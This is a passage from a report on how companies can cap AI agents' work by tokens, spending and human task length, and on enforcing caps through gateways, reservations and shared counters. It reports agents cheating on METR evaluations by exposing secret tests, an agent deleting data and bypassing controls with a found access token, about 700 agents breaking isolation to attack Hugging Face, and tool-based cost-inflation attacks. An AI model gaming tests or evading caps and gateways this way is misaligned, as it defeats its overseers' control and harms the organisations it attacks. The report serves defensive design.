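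The choice of model can affect how much work a dollar cap allows more than several years of falling prices do. In the same study, a task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, so $52.50 would pay for about six tasks with Astra and more than 950 with GLM. The two models didn't necessarily do the tasks equally well, but if a company switched to GLM and kept the same dollar cap, the cap would barely limit its agents.

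A token cap doesn't depend on prices, but it allows more work when models need fewer tokens for the same task. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models wrote fewer tokens per solved task on four of six sets of tasks, including the cyber tasks. Osogami describes the same weakness in limits on training computation, which fail when new methods produce the same ability with less computation. The table shows how different changes would affect the invented run's two caps, assuming that all repairs are separate runs sharing one budget.

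| Change | Repairs under a cap of 12.765 million tokens | Repairs under a cap of $52.50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| The company switches on caching | 1 | 7 |
| Prices halve | 1 | 2 |
| A new model needs half as many calls | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Prices halve and the new model needs half as many calls | 3.6 | 7 |
| A new model needs twice as many calls | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Halving the calls more than triples the number of repairs, because the calls that disappear are the later ones, which read the most.

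The case in the bottom row could really happen. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the gap remained on problems that every model solved. UK AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, even though they are better on average. So after a change of model, the ordering agent might stop partway through a repair it used to finish.

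Newer models can also do harder things with the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement between generations to models solving tasks that earlier ones couldn't, and solving them more consistently, rather than to using fewer tokens. With an unchanged budget, a new model might need as many tokens as the old one for the ordering repair but be able to complete a break-in that the old one couldn't.

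## Capping the length of the task in human working time

A cap on human task length could allow the ordering agent's four-hour repair and refuse a 20-hour break-in, whichever model did the work and however many tokens it used. The repair would still count as four hours if the agent wrote 2.5 times as fast or token prices halved. But timers and usage records don't measure human working time, so someone has to estimate it before the agent starts. The best-known method of measuring task length comes from METR.

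### How METR measures a task

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the same tasks as the agents. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools. METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If three people succeeded in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean would be 4 hours and the ordinary average about 4.7.

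One of the method's main developers at METR estimates that using ordinary averages would raise task lengths by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed attempts. If someone gives up after six hours, the task can take longer than six hours, so counting failures this way would raise the lengths further. Epoch AI notes that in METR's original data, people failed about half of their attempts at one-hour tasks, probably in part because they were paid in a way that rewarded giving up early.

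A task's length also depends on whose time is measured. METR's figures are closest to the time a new employee or a freelancer would need, since the people it hires have never seen the task before. Suppose a contractor would need four hours for the ordering repair and the engineer who wrote the software would need one. A two-hour cap would rule out the repair if it were based on the contractor's time but allow it if it were based on the engineer's, so the policy has to specify whose time to use.

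Even METR lacks measured human times for many of its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks, most of which people had attempted about four times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks, where a company is most likely to want a cap. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks it listed as taking eight hours or more.

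### From task lengths to a time horizon

To find a model's time horizon, METR runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of human length t. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means p falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, H, is the length at which p is one half. At that length, the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂(H) = α/β.

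For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon. With exactly that ratio, the curve simplifies to:

p = H / (H + t)

A model with a 4-hour horizon would then have a 50% chance of completing the ordering repair, an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing an eight-hour one. By extrapolation, it would have at least a 99% chance only on tasks that take a person 2.4 minutes or less. METR's author says that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

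The curve describes success across a collection of tasks, and an agent's success on a single task can be far from it. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company therefore could not predict well how the agent will do on a task just from knowing that it takes a person two hours.

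Nguyen and Fithian also found that length is a poor guide to difficulty for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on held-out tasks. On that curve, difficulty for agents hardly rises across that range, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Raising a cap from 5 minutes to 20 would therefore admit only slightly harder tasks, while raising it from 2 hours to 8 would admit much harder ones.

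The formula doesn't include the agent's own running time. If a company let the ordering agent run for 16 hours by the clock because of a 16-hour horizon, the agent could do 32 repairs, or 128 hours of human work.

### Refusing a task or refusing a model

"Nothing over four hours" can mean that the agent may not take on a task that would take a person more than four hours, or that the company may not use a model whose time horizon is above four hours. One rule can allow a use that the other forbids.

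| Request | Four-hour cap on the task | Four-hour cap on the model's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-minute price correction, by a model with a 16-hour horizon | Allowed | Refused |
| A 40-hour redesign, by a model with a 2-hour horizon | Refused | Allowed, with about a 5% chance of success |

A cap on the task restricts what people ask the agent to do. Nobody at the ordering company would ask it to break into a supplier's network. If the agent did, it would probably be during an approved repair, and the cap would have applied only to the repair. A cap on the model's horizon limits what the agent could achieve if it went beyond its instructions, but the company then can't use the better model for any of its other work. Neither rule would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which happened during a routine task.

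A model's 50% horizon is also too long to use as the task cap when the work needs high reliability. The agent fails half the time on tasks of that length, and some jobs need success rates of 98% or more. A METR author warns that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task.

A cap on the model's horizon also has to specify the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons for maths are similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a 4-hour horizon in software might therefore have one of 2.4 to 6 minutes when it has to click through a supplier's website. These comparisons are rough, because the paper often had to extrapolate beyond the lengths of the tasks in the nine existing sets it used. Epoch AI gives a more extreme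 example, due to Tamay Besiroglu, in which computers of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days when judged by chess.

Some models have no published horizon. METR says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were missing from it. Each measurement takes at least one to two weeks. A company with a horizon cap would have to decide whether to allow models that have no published figure.

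### Estimating the length before the work

A cap on task length requires an estimate of how long each request would take a person, and most requests have no measured human time to compare with. For example, a fault in the ordering software might take ten minutes or two days to fix, depending on its cause, and finding the cause is often most of the work. One commenter on *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, observes that nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone has solved it.

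The essay's deeper objection is that time is the wrong unit for measuring difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the second achievement three-fifths as hard. This is a serious problem when comparing models across all kinds of work. It matters less to a company with records of how long its own staff took on similar repairs, but even there, a four-hour change to the payment system carries very different risks from a four-hour change to the help pages.

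Errors in the estimates force the company to set the cap lower than it would like. Suppose its estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and it wants to refuse every task that would really take a person more than eight hours. It then has to refuse every task estimated at more than four hours, including some that a person could finish in little more than two.

### A long task in short pieces

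Under METR's definition, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on the problems separately. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

This is a sensible way to measure difficulty, but a cap based on it doesn't limit the total work an agent does. If the ordering agent makes 1,000 separate price corrections that would each take a person five minutes, each one is within a ten-minute cap, but together they amount to 83 hours of human work and at least 1,000 external actions.

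People can also get around the cap by splitting a task that really is long. The 32 steps of The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated 20-hour attack, average less than 38 minutes each, so someone who submitted them one at a time could get most of them past a one-hour cap. They would have to carry what the agent learned from each step to the next, and Epoch AI argues that this dependence on context is why long jobs don't divide neatly into short ones. A file of notes may be enough to carry that context over.

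Splitting a job can even let a model complete work longer than its own horizon. With the simplified curve, a model with a four-hour horizon has a 33% chance of completing an eight-hour job in one attempt. If someone divides the job into eight one-hour pieces, the model has an 80% chance of completing each piece, but only a 17% chance of completing all eight on the first try. If that person can check each piece and allow up to three attempts at it, the chance of finishing the job rises to 94%. This assumes that the attempts are independent. The real figure would be lower because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same things, but a cap on the model's horizon still doesn't firmly limit the length of job that a determined user can complete with it.

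The company could instead cap the total estimated human time of everything it gives the agent in a week. The 1,000 price corrections would then use 83 hours of the allowance, and nobody would have to decide which requests belong together. This cap limits the total amount of work, so a company worried about difficult tasks would still need a cap on each one.

### How far the measurements reach

A cap on the model's horizon would be least reliable for the most capable models. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A company with a four-hour cap couldn't tell from this estimate whether the model exceeded the cap. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

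The following month, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In some submissions, for example, it hid code that exposed a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

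| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Under a 40-hour cap, the model would pass if judged by the first and fail if judged by either of the others. The usual rule also gives a model a lower horizon the more it cheats, so a company could end up accepting a model partly because it cheats.

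UK AISI has run into the same limit with cyber tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts had been timed on just over a third of its tasks, and only six tasks took eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. UK AISI can still calculate horizons only because it stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Without that cap, models succeed so often that the curve never falls to 80%.

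A model's horizon therefore depends on its token budget. In later work, UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, and the 80% horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. If the company capped the 80% cyber horizon at 8 hours, the best models would be within the cap at the smaller budget but exceed it at the larger one. The larger budget also made the estimated trend in horizons over the past year about 60% steeper. In a July 2026 note, METR says more generally that a score at a fixed level of spending is unsatisfactory when results are still improving with more spending.

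METR has since changed its tests. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks chosen to show how the model might affect AI research. The tasks included a contest to train a small language model quickly and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer results for public models. The paper's full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

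Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour problem, but these results give reason to doubt that a single time horizon can cover both coding and judgement.

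Real work may differ from the tests even within software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that METR rated its earlier tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task had 3.2 of them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research work to argue that the 80% horizon for that work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, a cap based on published horizons may rule out models that are much less capable in practice than their horizons suggest.

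### Whether a token budget can replace the cap

A token budget applies while the agent works, so it would limit a break-in that began during an approved repair. It could replace a cap on task length if token use reliably indicated how long the task would take a person.

UK AISI has found a connection. It took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and for each one found the fewest tokens with which any tested agent had succeeded. The minimum rose with human task length, t, according to a power law:

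tokens = C × t^a

The exponent, a, was between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

UK AISI's post gives no value for C and describes the paper with the details as forthcoming. Its rounded examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. These token counts rise much faster than the formula predicts. Each step multiplies the tokens by about 1,000, but an hour is only 60 minutes and a working week about 40 hours, so the exponent would have to be 1.7 to 1.9. The first step could fit an exponent of 1 if "thousands" meant 50,000 and "millions" meant 3 million, but a 40-hour week would then take 120 million tokens, far short of billions. The examples are too rough to use for setting a budget.

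A company can avoid the missing constant by starting from a job it has already measured. The ordering repair has a human length of 4 hours and uses 12.765 million tokens, so:

human task length = 4 hours × (budget ÷ 12.765 million)^(1/a)

The right exponent depends on what the company wants to know. UK AISI's range of 0.7 to 1.0 comes from the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task. Its figures for 80% horizons imply a higher exponent of 1.5 to 1.7, because 20 times the tokens increased the task length only six or seven times. One likely reason is that an agent that has to succeed reliably needs enough tokens for its unlucky attempts too. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, gives an exponent in between, about 1.2, because tasks that take humans ten times as long needed about 15 times the reasoning tokens.

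| Token budget | Human length if a = 0.7 | If a = 1.0 | If a = 1.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 33 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 38 minutes |
| 12.8 million | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 25.5 million | 11 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| 128 million | 107 hours | 40 hours | 18 hours |

The conversion is tolerably accurate for budgets close to that of the job the company measured, but at ten times the budget, the answers differ by a factor of six. The invented run would fall outside the table, because doubling its calls nearly quadruples its tokens unless the harness shortens the history.

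The table also leaves out differences between tasks of the same length, which may be the larger source of error. Bai and colleagues compared the number of tokens agents used on programming problems with experts' ratings of how long the problems would take a person. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean that longer tasks always used more tokens and 0 would mean no relationship. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, and 11.1% of the problems rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average one rated at under 15 minutes.

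A company that set its budget at the average for the short problems, to keep out anything over an hour, would therefore still let through about one in nine of the long ones. It would also stop many of the short ones, because they use more than the average.

UK AISI has tested the relationship only on cyber and software tasks. In mathematics, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) plotted 3,840 attempts by models at 50 problems against the times of the five fastest people to solve each one. The models wrote more and failed more often on problems that took these people longer, but no single power law fitted all the attempts.

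The relationship is more useful for ruling out long tasks than for identifying them. If no agent has completed a certain kind of 20-hour task with fewer than 30 million tokens, as with The Last Ones, a budget of 10 million probably prevents it. A shared token budget also counts every piece of a split task, which a cap on each request can't do. But the 30 million figure is only the lowest that testers have seen so far. More attempts can only lower it, and UK AISI expects it may move as models improve.

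## Enforcing a cap across calls, sub-agents and restarts

A budget of 10 million tokens prevents a break-in that needs 30 million only if one counter covers everything the agent does. If each sub-agent has its own counter, or the count resets to zero after a crash, the agent can use several times the budget without any counter exceeding the limit. Caps on external actions and elapsed time can fail in the same way. A company must therefore decide where to put the counter and whose activity it counts.

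### Where the counter can sit

| Place | What it can count | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Only what the model keeps track of | Nothing, if the model ignores them | Anything the model forgets |
| The harness | Its own agent's model calls and tool calls | Its own agent | Background programs and agents on other machines |
| A gateway | All calls that pass through it, from any agent | Any of those calls, before it goes out | Calls that take another route |
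| The model provider | Tokens and spending on the account | All model calls on the account | Which calls belong to one run |
| The cloud account | Use of its own services | Access to those services | Work done elsewhere |

Instructions are the weakest place for a cap, because an agent that loses count simply carries on.

The harness is the natural place to start enforcing a cap, but it usually keeps the count for only one agent on one machine. If the count exists only in the harness's memory, a crash erases it. An agent with command-line access may also be able to start a second copy of the harness, which would begin counting from zero.

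A gateway is a separate program between the company's agents and the services they use. It can keep one count for an agent and its nine sub-agents, preserve that count through a crash, and block a call before it reaches a service. This works only if the agents have no other way to reach the model or the ordering system.

The model provider counts tokens for billing, and a customer's software can't switch that counter off. But the provider receives each model call as a separate request. Customers' software calls Anthropic's models through an interface called an API, and Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had "no reliable way" to link separate API requests into sessions of agent activity. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because that is its own product, and a later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 of them. If the ordering company built its own agent, Anthropic would receive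 150 requests and couldn't reliably tell whether they came from one repair or ten.

Providers' spending limits therefore tend to cover larger units. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists limits per organisation at OpenAI and per workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, at Anthropic. With a workspace limit of $2,000, a runaway ordering agent could spend the cost of 38 repairs before the provider stopped it, along with every other agent in the workspace. Khan recommends using such a limit as an outer limit, with a finer cap on each agent.

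The cloud account that hosts the ordering system can count changes to the live database and cut off access, but it has no record of customer messages sent through another company's email service.

### Reserving before a call or counting after it

Many products add up the cost after each call and stop the agent once the total has passed the cap. By then, the company has already paid for the call that crossed it.

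Suppose the ordering company sets a cap of $50. After 146 model calls the agent has spent $49.93, so the software allows another. That call costs 64 cents, and the run ends at $50.57. The overshoot is small because one call costs little compared with the cap. But suppose 16 sub-agents share the $50, and each is about to make a 64-cent call when the total is $49.93. All 16 calls pass the check, and the total rises to $60.17, which is 20% over the cap.

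The gateway can prevent this by reserving the money first. Before each call, it works out the most the call could cost and sets that amount aside. If the remaining budget can't cover the reservation, the gateway refuses the call. After a permitted call, it records the actual cost and releases the rest:

remaining budget = cap − spent − reserved

The gateway can measure the text the model will read, and the company can set a maximum length for the reply. If that maximum is 8,000 tokens, the ordering agent's 146th call could cost up to 78 cents, including 62 cents for reading. The agent has spent $49.30 after 145 calls, which leaves only 70 cents, so the gateway refuses the next one. The call would probably have cost 63 cents and fitted within the cap, but refusing it ensures that the company stays within its budget, at the expense of leaving a little unspent.

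A cap on external actions needs the same order of events. If the harness counts a message only after the email service confirms it, 16 sub-agents can all read a count of 49 and each send a message, bringing the total to 65 when the cap is 50. If the connection fails before a confirmation arrives, the message should stay in the count until someone finds out whether it was sent.

Khan compared the two methods on a task in which an agent keeps retrying a failed step, with a cap of two cents. Five existing setups each exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Three of them limited steps rather than spending, and the other two tracked spending but checked it after each call. Khan's software, which reserves money before each call, never exceeded the cap in its 30 runs. Each setup's runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off most of the randomness in the model's replies, so they provide little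 more evidence than a single run. Khan's software also stayed within the cap in all of a further 160 runs with varied randomness, which are better evidence.

Reservations tie up money, though. Khan's default method estimates a call's length from its size in bytes, adds a safety margin, and reserves four to six times the call's actual cost. Suppose $5 remains and each call costs 25 cents. Sixteen sub-agents could make one call each for a total of $4, but if the gateway reserves $1.25 per call, only four can call at once. Counting tokens exactly before each call removes most of the excess, but it took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call in Khan's tests. That would add two to four and a half minutes to the ordering agent's repair.

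### A catalogue of 63 overspending incidents

Khan also collected reports of agents that had overspent. Khan first selected projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that concerned language-model agents, had at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks), and either offered a budget setting or had a fault report with overspending in the title. Khan then searched the projects' fault reports for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates. The 110 reports came from 21 projects and were dated 2023 to 2026.

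Khan classifies 63 of the 110 as confirmed incidents, in which a user described a cost overrun. In another 28, a project's developers acknowledged that a limit was missing or broken. Fourteen are requests for a limit, and five are borderline. The largest single loss was about $2,150. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days.

A second person labelled the reports without seeing Khan's labels. The two agreed well on whether a report described a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a developer's statement or a feature request, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. However, the figure of 63 comes from a different division of the same reports, which readers can't reproduce by filtering the published labels. Agreement on the causes was only 0.44. Retry loops were the most common cause, with 27 of the 110 reports, and 11 reports involved agents that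 delegated work to others, but these counts could change with a different reader.

Khan says the catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents overspend. It includes projects partly because they had such problems, and it leaves out closed products and companies that never publicly reported a loss. Nobody knows how many runs the users of these 21 projects made, so there is no total to compare the cases against. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without the cost-related search terms and found possible cases in 12 of them. This suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but a project with one bad run in a million would count the same as a project with one in ten.

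Khan also found no case in which a limit stopped the overspending before a user had paid. This is weak evidence against existing limits, because people have little reason to report a fault when a cap works.

### Sub-agents that check at the same moment

The delegation reports led Khan to test a shared counter. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and each made one call that cost 23 units. In the unguarded version, all three checked the budget before any had recorded its spending, so each saw enough money for its own call, and together they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 runs.

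Khan's abstract has three guarded versions, but the results table has four. None overshot in 30 runs, though they are not equally informative.

| Version | Budget | Calls made per run | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded counter | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 |
| Counter with a lock, in another programming language | 60 | 1 | 1 |

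A lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve money from it. The first locked version is the real test of the lock, because it had the same calls and budget as the unguarded version and let through only the calls that fitted. The version with 100 units couldn't have overshot, since its three calls cost only 69, and the version in the last row couldn't have either, because Khan used a much shorter request that cost one unit. The first split version stayed within budget only because it did no work. Each sub-agent received 20 units, but the software had to reserve 31 for a call.

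Khan mainly proposes writing budgets in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program in which two sub-agents use the same money, so a programmer can't forget the lock. But Khan's results show that a correctly locked counter holds the cap just as well, and most of the agent software in the catalogue uses Python, which lacks this protection. The Rust version also keeps its budget inside one program. If the ordering company runs agents on several servers, it needs a separate service that every agent checks before spending.

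### Spending that the counter can't see

A reservation is reliable only if it rests on a good estimate of the most a call could cost. Hidden reasoning is hard to estimate, and Khan puts its volume at 5 to 50 times that of the visible text. With some models, the maximum reply length doesn't limit this reasoning. If the ordering agent wrote 600 visible tokens on a late call and 50 times as many hidden ones, the hidden text would add 60 cents and nearly double the price of the call. Khan advises first using the provider's limit on reasoning, then adding that limit to each reservation.

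The provider's usage record can also be wrong or incomplete. If a program cancels a reply partway through, for example, the final count may never arrive. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions with a provider that reported half of the real usage, and 666 exceeded the cap, by 14% on average. When the provider reported a fifth, all 1,000 exceeded it, by 138% on average. Comparing the count with the true bill after every three calls reduced these figures to 593 sessions and 23%. Few companies can get a true bill that often, but a daily comparison would at least show that the counter was wrong.

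### One run, however often it restarts

A run lasts until the agent next stops, so the company has to decide whether a crash counts as a stop. If it does, an agent with a cap of 50 external actions per run that crashes after 35 can take another 50 when the software restarts it. A run should end only when a person gets the chance to decide what happens next. The restarted agent then continues from 35, and an agent that sleeps until a scheduled alarm also keeps its count, because nobody has approved more work.

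The company can issue a run number whenever a person approves some work. The gateway stores the count under that number, outside the agent, and refuses any call without a valid run number. A sub-agent uses its parent's number, and so does an agent that another agent starts indirectly, for example by adding a job to a queue. An agent can still save notes and use them to continue the work in its next approved run, which has a new count, so the company also needs to cap the total over a longer period, such as a week.

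Starting a sub-agent must not increase the total budget. Suppose the ordering agent has a budget of $60, has spent $20 and starts four sub-agents. Whether total spending stays within $60 depends on the budget the sub-agents inherit.

| What each sub-agent receives | Amount | Most the whole run can spend |
|---|---|---|
| A new budget | $60 | $300 |
| A copy of what the parent has left | $40 | $220 |
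| An equal share of what the parent has left | $8 | $60 |

The first two totals assume that sub-agents don't start sub-agents of their own. If they can, neither rule limits the run as a whole. The last rule holds at every level, because the parent's share and the sub-agents' shares never add up to more than the parent had left.

Fixed shares can leave money unused, as in Khan's test where each sub-agent had too little for one call. A common pool avoids this, but some sub-agents may get more of it than others. When Khan had four sub-agents share a pool of five cents, they completed 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls. Together they spent four cents, within the cap. A company could combine the two methods by giving each sub-agent a small guaranteed share and keeping the rest in a pool.

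The same arithmetic applies to external actions. Deadlines need a different rule because time passes for all agents at once. A sub-agent should inherit the clock time at which its parent must stop. If each sub-agent got a new 30 minutes instead, an agent could start a successor in its 29th minute, the successor could do the same, and the work could continue indefinitely.

### Attacks that make an agent spend

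An attacker can also cause overspending deliberately, without access to the company's passwords. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use a tool run by someone else. If that tool is malicious, it can return an answer that looks useful but is far longer than necessary. The harness keeps the answer in the history, so the company pays for the model to read it again on every later call.

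Suppose such a tool gave the ordering agent 50,000 useless tokens after its tenth call. The agent would reread them on each of the remaining 140 calls, which comes to 7 million tokens, or $28 without caching. The repair might still succeed, so nobody would have an obvious reason to investigate.

Zhang and colleagues could calculate the cost of 69 attacked sessions. The most expensive cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions, and 51 of the 69 cost more than 10 cents. They then tried a set of limits that the harness checks before it sends a tool's result back to the model. They replayed 41 recorded attacks against these limits at three levels of strictness, and the limits halted every one. The cost limit stops later calls but not the call that crosses it, so in one trace, which they built to produce long replies, spending reached 10.5 cents under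 a 10-cent limit.

The limit on growth in the model's input usually triggered first. That makes sense for this attack, because the unusually long answer appears immediately, while the total cost builds up over several calls.

A fixed cap also interrupted legitimate work. With a 10-cent cap and no attack, an agent using Mistral Small 4 finished 13 of 24 long tasks, compared with 22 when the harness released more money each time it verified progress. The evidence comes from one model and 24 tasks, but the approach suits a company that can check progress automatically. The check must not rely on reports from the agent or the tool, because an attacker could fake them to get more money. The company should also keep an overall maximum, because a long series of small, genuine steps could otherwise extend the budget indefinitely.

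Deleting old tool results from the history would reduce the cost of such attacks, but agents often need those results. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases after the harness deleted them. When the harness instead replaced them with short factual summaries, agents succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with another.

### One-time budgets and a recovery pool

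*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines reservation, inheritance and restarts in one design. A program the company controls, called the host, divides a task into subtasks before the agent starts. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones. Each subtask gets one token budget, and retrying it, restarting the agent or giving it another name doesn't produce a second.

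The host sets the budget to a high estimate of what a subtask needs, based on earlier runs without attacks. Every model call and tool call goes through a gateway, which reserves tokens before a model call and reconciles the reservation with actual use afterwards. The gateway also limits the number, duration and output size of tool calls. The host, not the agent, checks the business records directly to decide when a subtask is complete.

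A subtask that runs out of tokens can draw on a recovery pool. The company sets the pool aside at the start as a fixed share of the total, and nothing refills it. All subtasks in a run also share a limit on the number of recovery attempts.

Suppose the ordering company allows 16 million tokens for a repair and puts 1.6 million of them in the recovery pool. It gives the agent 5 million to find the fault, 6 million to fix it and 3 million to test the result, which leaves 400,000 unallocated. If the agent uses its 5 million without finding the fault, it can continue with at most the 1.6 million in the pool, even if it restarts ten times. Any tokens it uses from the pool are no longer available for fixing or testing.

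Chen and colleagues tested the design on simulated customer-service work, such as airline bookings and phone support. When not under attack, an agent using a Qwen model completed 76% of tasks both with and without the design, and used almost the same number of tokens. With a DeepSeek model, completion rose from 83% without the design to 86% with it. The researchers then attacked the Qwen agent in three ways, and the table gives the results at the highest intensity of each.

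| Attack | Tokens per task without the design | With the design | Reduction | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | Down 3 points |
| Useless text repeatedly added to the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | Down 14 points |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | Up 5 points |

In the second attack, the agent completed 43% of its tasks with the design and 57% without it, so part of the saving came from leaving tasks unfinished. The small saving on false errors is less worrying because that attack had added relatively few tokens.

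Across all intensities of the three attacks, the agent completed between 55% and 64% of its tasks with the recovery pool and between 21% and 31% without it. It used less than 40% of the pool on average for each attack. One-time budgets without a reserve would therefore have ended many tasks that needed only a little more budget.

The comparison agent had the same limits on time and steps but no token budget, so the experiment can't show how much of the saving an ordinary token cap would have achieved. The design also needs subtasks that the company can list in advance and check automatically. That fits an airline booking better than the ordering repair, where nobody knows what needs fixing until the agent finds the fault.

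Chen and colleagues' limit on total tokens holds only if the agent can't bypass the gateway, and they exclude bypasses from the attacks they consider. The agent at PocketOS found an access token on the user's machine and called the cloud provider directly. A gateway wouldn't have recorded that call. To prevent bypasses, the ordering company would have to keep all passwords and access tokens at the gateway and block every network connection from the agent's machine except the one to the gateway. The company can test this by leaving a harmless access token where the agent might find it and checking that the token doesn't work from the agent's machine.

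### Caps on single agents and a group of about 1,200

During a test of their cyber abilities in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

At this scale, caps on individual agents still allow a large total. If 1,200 agents could each take 50 external actions, together they could take 60,000 without any of them exceeding its cap. Token budgets for individual agents have the same weakness. No model has finished The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated takeover of a network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Divided among 1,200 agents, that is 25,000 tokens each, less than the ordering agent uses in its first three calls. Agents that shared the work would waste tokens by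 reading the same material, but even if they needed ten times as many tokens in total, each would use only 250,000.

Inherited budgets don't solve this when the agents belong to separate runs, because they have no common parent. The company needs another cap on everything that runs in the same test or on the same account. The gateway can also limit how often all the agents together contact any one outside organisation. Such a limit might stop 700 agents that converge on one target while letting agents with unrelated work continue.

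With a cap on the whole group, one faulty agent can use up the allowance and stop everyone else's work, so the company still needs a smaller cap on each run.

### Stopping safely, and practising it

A cap is useful only if the agent's work stops when the cap is reached. When the ordering agent reaches its cap, it may have a script halfway through a price list, a sub-agent on another machine, a program running in the background and an alarm set for 3 a.m. Ending the agent's model calls doesn't directly stop any of these.

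The company should first block changes to the live system by cancelling the run number at the gateway and suspending the agent's passwords and access tokens. It can then end the model calls, sub-agents and background programs, and cancel any alarms and automatic restarts. If a half-finished change would be dangerous, the ordering system can apply either all of it or none of it. A stop in the middle of a price update would then leave customers with the old prices instead of a mixture of old and new ones.

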